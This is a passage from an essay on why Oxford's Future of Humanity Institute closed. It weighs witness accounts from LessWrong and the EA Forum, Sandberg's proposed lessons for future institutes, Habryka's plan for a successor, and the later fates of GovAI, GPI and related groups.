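On LessWrong, Ben Pace shared what he described as gossip that much of the trouble came from FHI's attempts to expand through GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme, Cotton-Barratt's two-year scheme for young researchers. Both involved hiring a lot of junior people, which the university disliked. Pace also blamed the general quality of the bureaucracy, which had supposedly told FHI to remove its plants because the university could not commit to watering them. Kulveit replied that this seemed misleading, or at best a small part of the story. He was at FHI when the freeze began, so his warning carries more weight than the rumour, but it does not explain what else happened.

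Sandberg's own explanation also involves growth. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he compares Oxford to a coral reef, a hard structure built up haphazardly and full of holes where colourful fish can hide. FHI was one such fish, but it "grew too big for its hole". It then had to either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

According to Ough, FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly to this. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, described a deeper mismatch, in which the Faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. Large grants with few conditions made FHI freer to ignore what the Faculty valued, just as it was asking the Faculty to process more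 and more appointments.

The growth explanation fits the timing of the freeze well and doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. GovAI began in 2017, and the Research Scholars Programme and the £13.3m grant followed in 2018, two years before the freeze. But Timpson also became chair in 2018, so the dates can't be used to separate the effect of growth from that of a new chair. Growth also can't explain all the friction, because by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account FHI was already on bad terms with the Faculty's administration in 2011, when it was still a small group.

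FHI might also have avoided closure by leaving the university; GovAI left and survived. FHI's senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, becoming independent, or keeping Bostrom as head of research while a chief executive ran the institute. According to Ough, they were reluctant to leave because they valued the association with Oxford.

### Could Bostrom's email have caused it?

Readers on both forums asked whether Bostrom's 1996 email had led to the closure. He sent it at 23 to a mailing list of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human biology. In it he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of the blunt speech he liked, and he used a racial slur. In his apology he repudiated the email, but added that whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Some FHI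 staff disapproved of the apology as well.

The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain it. In a comment on harfe's post, someone Oxford had consulted in a review of FHI's position said relations had already been highly dysfunctional before the controversy.

It could still have affected the decision in late 2023 not to renew the contracts. For about seven months the university barred Bostrom from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work. Ough reports that the university also refused to discuss the institute's future with his staff, saying this was a matter for the director. So FHI could barely negotiate when it badly needed to. Its reputation had also suffered again, only months after FTX collapsed. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

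Bostrom told Ough he had asked the university whether the email played any part in the closure, and that it said no. Oxford has not contradicted this. But Bostrom has an obvious interest in that answer, and the university had reason to avoid a more controversial one. The email may have made it easier for the Faculty to end an institute it already found troublesome, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

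### Was FHI too activist for a university?

Under harfe's post, MathiasKB sympathized with Oxford, thinking that the line between scientific inquiry and activism had become blurred at FHI by the end. MathiasKB gave the example of a paper proposing a new British institute for biological security. MathiasKB agreed with the paper but did not think it belonged in a university.

Another commenter replied that Oxford was unlikely to have objected to this, because social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many far more controversial than a proposal for a biosecurity institute during a pandemic. The commenter thought some of FHI's other topics were more likely to have put academics off.

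The reply is convincing, and the final report contains some further evidence for it. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford Martin School, part of the university, wanted its institutes to show how their research could change the world and was happy to support their policy work. The Faculty may have felt differently, but nobody in either thread and none of Ough's sources reported that it had complained about FHI's policy papers.

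### How much did each witness see?

| Person | Time at FHI | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2006 to 2024 | Was a researcher, not an administrator; the closure ended his job |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Four years from 2011 | Left well before the freeze; his main story reflects well on him |
| Flynn | Three and a half years, including 2017 | Was writing a tribute to the colleagues who had dealt with the Faculty |
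| Cotton-Barratt | Until August 2021 | The public knows his letter only through Ough's summary |
| Kulveit | 2018 to 2023 | Said on LessWrong that the story was incomplete, without telling the rest |
| Habryka | Outsider | Admired FHI's independence and wanted to host a successor |
| Pace | Outsider | Was repeating what others had told him |

Ó hÉigeartaigh is the most informative of the forum witnesses, because he dealt with the Faculty himself and gave details that others could check. He was still working with Oxford to find a solution in 2022, after he had left. His forum profile, Sean_o_h, lists positions at both Cambridge centres that Habryka criticised, which gave him a reason to defend them but no obvious reason to blame Bostrom. He also warned readers that his frustration might colour his view. But his ranking of the causes is a prediction, as he said, and neither he nor any other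 commenter saw the Faculty decide on the freeze.

### What did Oxford say?

Oxford sent Ough the statement it had already issued about the closure. The university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that after doing so "the decision was made" to close FHI. It acknowledged the institute's important contribution to an emerging field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. It did not say in the statement who made the decision or why. Nor did it mention the freeze, the contracts or any fault on FHI's part, so it neither confirmed nor denied any of the commenters' explanations.

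The only more specific reason comes from Bostrom, who said the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This is a plausible explanation for the freeze, since FHI was then at its largest. It is harder to accept for late 2023, because FHI had shrunk back to its 2017 size by mid-2022. But even a smaller FHI could be a burden. When Singh left, the Faculty had to lend the institute a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of her hours.

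Ough's article and book contain very little else from the Faculty's side. Timpson declined to comment. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. Another academic, who had links to the Faculty, spoke to Ough for the book but was sympathetic to FHI and lamented that a team working on global threats had been "killed by paperwork". Asterisk, which published the article, discloses that it receives funding from Open Philanthropy, which is a reason for some caution, though Ough reported plenty of criticism of Bostrom.

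Ough also reports in his book that, within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, to be based in the Faculty that had housed FHI. He assumes that the lab was meant to replace FHI. Even if he is wrong, the Faculty was evidently willing to host work on the future of AI, so it probably objected more to FHI itself than to the subject.

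## What lessons did they propose for future institutes?

Sandberg ended the final report with advice for anyone who wanted to start another FHI, presented as reasons why the institute had become what it was. EA Forum readers almost at once questioned the short contracts and the strain that shielding researchers from paperwork put on people. On LessWrong, people mostly discussed Habryka's plan for a successor. Some of the organisations they mentioned have since closed and others have carried on, which provides a rough test of the advice.

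### Short contracts

Sandberg's main reason for FHI's two- and three-year contracts was that firing someone is "basically impossible" at Oxford, so FHI could take a chance on an unusual candidate only if the job had a fixed end date. He thought the policy also selected for people who loved the work rather than careerists, since FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of the people it hired.

In the EA Forum thread on Sandberg's report, Chappell replied that short contracts also exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who could contribute a lot but would never leave a tenured post for a temporary one. He didn't think this made them careerists. At the rate Sandberg gives, a typical recruit had about a 70% chance of needing another job within three years. A tenured academic might have had better odds, but would also have had more to lose.

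Another commenter, ClimateDoc, thought these contracts probably caused a lot of mental health problems and put off people who couldn't cope with the uncertainty. ClimateDoc also pointed out that the policy bypassed the university's procedures for dismissing staff. Founders might do better to set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

This last point is the most useful because it removes Sandberg's main reason for the policy. An independent institute can dismiss people who don't work out, so it has less need to give everyone an end date. Readers of Habryka's proposal could easily have missed this, because he quoted Sandberg's advice on contracts without the sentences about the university, leaving only the 30% figure and the remark about careerists.

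The policy also fits poorly with Sandberg's advice to take a long view. He wrote that FHI succeeded by working on topics before they became fashionable and by "staying in the game", and that the challenge was to create enough stability for this. FHI had a stable core, since Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg were there in both 2007 and 2024. Without such a core, a founder who copied the contracts would have too much turnover to take a long view.

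Academic leave is a partial solution to Chappell's objection, because an academic on leave can accept a temporary job without giving up a permanent one, provided the home university agrees. Vivalt, for example, explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI and would return in the autumn to teach.

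### The people who did the paperwork

Sandberg recommended tolerating eccentrics and creating "a protective bubble" to shield them from the university's bureaucracy. At FHI, the operations staff provided this protection, and Bostrom praises their "heroic efforts" in the report. Andrew Snyder-Beattie cleared his in-tray over weekends, Flynn, who had a Yale law degree, volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks, and Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks.

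Flynn confirmed that Singh's account of five 21-hour days was not an exaggeration, and said that no one should work that hard. He was grateful to his colleagues and believed they had kept FHI alive long enough for its work to spread. But he said their sacrifices later had terrible consequences for their health, family lives and sometimes careers. He had mixed feelings about encouraging people to venerate them, because he didn't want anyone else to make the same sacrifices.

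Ó hÉigeartaigh strongly agreed and said this "hero" culture had contributed to his own departure. He said people at FHI were very nice about it, but they praised colleagues for working absurd hours when they should have been fixing a system that clearly didn't work. He accepted that fixing it might have been impossible later, once both sides were angry and the freeze had begun, but was sure it had been possible in his time. He also said the Faculty was not the only source of the workload.

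Sandberg advised founders to hire curious operations staff who understand the institute's aims, and noted that most of FHI's best administrators had joined its discussions and helped write papers. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve Flynn's problem and could make it worse, since people who believe in a mission are easier to overwork. Flynn's case for the sacrifice also applies much less today. He thought FHI had once been nearly alone in its work, but by 2024 dozens of organisations were continuing it.

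### Structure, money and credentials

FHI gave little weight to plans, process and hierarchy, and held very few organisational meetings. Sandberg describes the benefits fondly. He often failed to reach his office in the morning because someone drew him into a conversation about research. He and the late Peter Eckersley, a research associate, started the AI Objectives Institute while putting off work on a joint paper.

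He also admits that the lack of structure sometimes backfired. "Flexible structure is better than little structure," he writes, and an organisation needs more structure as it grows. When FHI's funding increased, the institute let people set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy, and Sandberg says it did not manage the change in scale very well. He doesn't say at what size a founder should stop relying on informality, but FHI's early arrangements, with three salaried researchers and a director, are a poor model for an institute of forty.

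Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. FHI's early history supports this conclusion. He quoted an old LessWrong comment in which the writer explained that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less important work to get them, and worried that private donors would then hold that work against it.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was large and unrestricted, but much of it went unspent, first because the Faculty had limited capacity for hiring and then because of a hiring freeze. Founders inside a university therefore need a firm agreement with their host about hiring as well as a generous donor.

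Sandberg objected to Oxford's credential requirements partly because he thought they were unfair. The university made it very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He says this harmed minorities and in some cases practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter liked the idea that a successor could hire an anthropologist if it needed one, and could pursue work that academics would not recognise as research. The same commenter warned that FHI's place at Oxford might have been vital for attracting such good philosophers.

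### Can anyone copy FHI's culture?

One FHI member, whom Sandberg quotes anonymously, doubted that any of these arrangements had been decisive. The member saw "no cookie-cutter template" for FHI, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. An administrator who copied its organisational structure would be running a cargo cult, imitating the institute's form without what had made it work. Still, the member thought FHI had proved that such an institute could exist, and believed its culture had already spread through the rationalist and effective altruist networks.

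This view is hard to test, since anyone can explain a failed successor by saying it had the wrong people. In practice, it implies that founders should find their researchers before they design the organisation. Sandberg's conclusion was slightly different. He thought the key question for a founder was which important topics to aim at, and that those topics should stay central to the administration as well as the research.

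In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg also passed on a friend's suggestion that perhaps every organisation should close after 20 years and, if it was still useful, start again without the "accumulated dross". He had seen movements decline as imitators moved in and the original members left or turned into gatekeepers. He was glad that FHI had not become "pointlessly self-perpetuating", though he thought it had closed too soon.

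FHI lasted 19 years, so a time limit would hardly have changed when it closed. It might have let staff plan for a known end, whereas the freeze wore the institute down for more than three years. But an institute in its eighteenth year would find it hard to recruit anyone or start an ambitious project.

### Habryka's "FHI of the West"

Habryka wanted to start a replacement for FHI himself. In *Express interest in an FHI of the West*, he argued that there was no longer anywhere for people to work together on open-ended research about humanity's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-running AI safety group in Berkeley, was moving from research towards advocacy. The closest remaining group was a team at Open Philanthropy, which he thought was not the best home for such work.

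Lightcone would give researchers and entrepreneurs financial support, a place on its campus in downtown Berkeley, and help with practical matters such as visas and fundraising. No university oversaw Lightcone. Habryka guessed that he could raise the money. He was less sure whether enough great researchers would want to work with him, and he acknowledged that Bostrom was a more skilled researcher than anyone at Lightcone.

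The most detailed reply came from someone who had spent time at FHI. Other commenters call him Owen, and he is almost certainly Owen Cotton-Barratt. He welcomed the attempt but wanted a plan based on present circumstances. For years FHI had been one of the only places where people could seriously discuss these subjects, and it had benefited from Oxford's respectability. By 2024 much larger communities existed for such discussions, so a new institute would meet a less urgent need and would not be the obvious place to go.

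He thought Habryka should begin by finding one or more research leads, who could do for the new institute what Bostrom had done for FHI:

- **Judging what matters:** Bostrom had little patience in seminars for work that was unimportant or meant to show off, and others learned from his example.
- **Choosing people:** He was good at picking those who would really contribute, who were not always the keenest. This sometimes meant turning away people who would have added a little.
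- **Attracting people:** His ideas made others want to visit, talk to him and give seminars.

Cotton-Barratt guessed that Habryka could think of ten to thirty plausible candidates, and should approach them directly. A public call for interest was a weak way to find out whether enough people would join, because each person's decision depends on who is already there. A researcher with a good job may turn down an institute with no staff but agree to join if three colleagues they admire already work there.

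He also suggested starting with short gatherings. Lightcone could probably persuade excellent people to come for a week or two, even if they would not move to Berkeley. If that went well, it could offer paid visits of one to three months, and only later consider a permanent group. This approach would also have suited the mid-career academics Chappell was worried about, and it would be easier to fund. On the EA Forum, one commenter doubted that the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, was the right early backer for a project costing seven figures a year, but thought it might pay for preliminary tests of a big idea.

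Some people thought Habryka could fill the leading role himself. One called him "literal top choice" to head such an institute, and argued that Bell Labs and the Institute for Advanced Study had often done well without a star researcher in charge. Cotton-Barratt agreed that Habryka was a great fit for running the infrastructure, but said that leading the research was a different job, and that Habryka's record in it had impressed him less. The examples don't really settle the matter, because Bell Labs had plenty of stars for others to come and work with, even if its director may not have been one.

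The name "FHI of the West" was unpopular. One commenter said that Lightcone came out of a Berkeley tradition, shaped by MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, that had often been in tension with FHI's way of thinking. Another pointed out that Oxford is already in the West. Habryka agreed that no institute should launch under the name, which had begun as an internal joke about American universities that call themselves "the Harvard of the West". He said he had never intended to create a clone of FHI.

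He was more specific about the differences when someone asked how much the institute would take into account the possibility of transformative AI within ten years. He replied that it would do so a lot. Since events were speeding up, he wanted researchers to publish blog posts and comments, and perhaps hold live panels, instead of writing books or spending months on academic review. He also saw the danger of following the news too closely. Under such a policy, Bostrom might never have spent five years turning one chapter into *Superintelligence*. Habryka's approach suits questions that will be out of date in a year better than it suits the kind of work he most admired FHI for.

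### The comparison with Constellation

Cotton-Barratt also told Habryka to consider how he would fit in alongside Constellation, a Berkeley workspace for people in AI safety. He thought Constellation had some of FHI's virtues but focused more on what was already known to be important. He imagined a visitor with a model of how aliens might build artificial general intelligence. People at Constellation would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch and go back to work, whereas at FHI four people would spend three hours at a whiteboard and one would offer to draft a paper. He added that it would have been easier at FHI to question whether AI was dangerous at all.

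He did not want Constellation to change, and said his impression might be out of date. Someone who worked there replied that he had missed the main cause. Most people at Constellation had jobs with defined tasks, while FHI had employed people to research whatever they liked, so FHI's researchers had more time to think about aliens. This person accepted that there was probably a cultural difference too, but guessed it was smaller. Cotton-Barratt thought jobs mattered mostly because they shaped the culture. In his experience, even people at FHI whose main job was something else often spent time on the big open questions.

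The two explanations overlap but lead to different advice. If jobs are the main cause, a founder mostly needs money to pay researchers without assigning them topics. If culture matters more, that money won't be enough, and later recruits will pick up the habits of the first few people. Cotton-Barratt's observation about FHI's other staff is some evidence for the second view. But those staff were surrounded by colleagues with free time, so the founder would have to pay for that time in either case.

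### What happened next

GovAI is the best evidence for ClimateDoc's advice to leave the university. It left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and outlived FHI, and in April 2024 Sandberg credited it with "great success" as an independent organisation. But it was easier to move than the rest of FHI would have been, because it had a defined subject, was already FHI's largest team, and had spent four years building a reputation under Oxford's name. It fits Sandberg's description of FHI as a greenhouse that raised new fields and then set them free. Its success is weaker evidence that broad, speculative research could survive outside a university.

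The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was the obvious example of how to stay inside a university. In the comments on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, gwern named it as the closest thing to FHI still at Oxford and suggested learning from it. GPI did the conventional academic work that FHI had neglected. Its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals, and it held 20 academic workshops and ran two series of memorial lectures. People from its predoctoral programme in economics went on to universities including Berkeley, Chicago and MIT.

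The Global Priorities Institute nevertheless closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, and gave no reason on its website's farewell page. Money may have played a part. Open Philanthropy had supported GPI in February 2023 and later recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for its running costs. Before the closure, Vivalt, who was resigning for personal reasons, wrote on the EA Forum that funding was less freely available than it had been. But she also said that a commenter had given a misleading impression of GPI's finances, and that GPI had decided to run its fellowship for doctoral students less often mainly because it took so much of researchers' time.

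None of this shows why GPI closed, and there is no public evidence that the university froze its hiring as it had frozen FHI's. GPI may still be a good example of how to maintain good relations with a faculty. But conventional academic success did not keep it open, and it lasted less than half as long as FHI.

Bostrom had an alternative to Oxford, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which was registered as a company in August 2023, a few months before the Faculty said it would not renew FHI's contracts. Its director was Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI and GPI, and by April 2024 Bostrom was its principal researcher, according to his website. A commenter noted at the time that the initiative did not seem to have a website. "Macrostrategy" was FHI's word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future, so Bostrom at least intended to continue the same research.

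Others put their hopes in a wider group of institutes. Three days after FHI closed, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician and friend of Sandberg's, wrote that its ideas could survive at places it had helped to inspire (Haggstrom 2024). He named CSER, GPI, the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts and the Mimir Center at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. GPI closed fifteen months later. Sandberg had wanted several separate institutes partly so that the field could survive the loss of any one of them. Some of the research has continued since both Oxford institutes closed, for example in Moorhouse's work at Forethought with MacAskill, whom GPI's website lists among its staff.

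It is unclear whether Lightcone ever formally dropped Habryka's plan. In December 2025, habryka (2025) asked for donations to LessWrong and Lightcone's campus, Lighthaven, in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*. Lightcone said on its fundraising page that it needed about $2 million for the next year, mostly to develop LessWrong and related projects. It had also worked on the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. A research institute costing seven figures a year would have been a large addition to that budget. The one- or two-week gatherings that Cotton-Barratt suggested would be a much cheaper way to begin, and Lightcone already has a venue for them.
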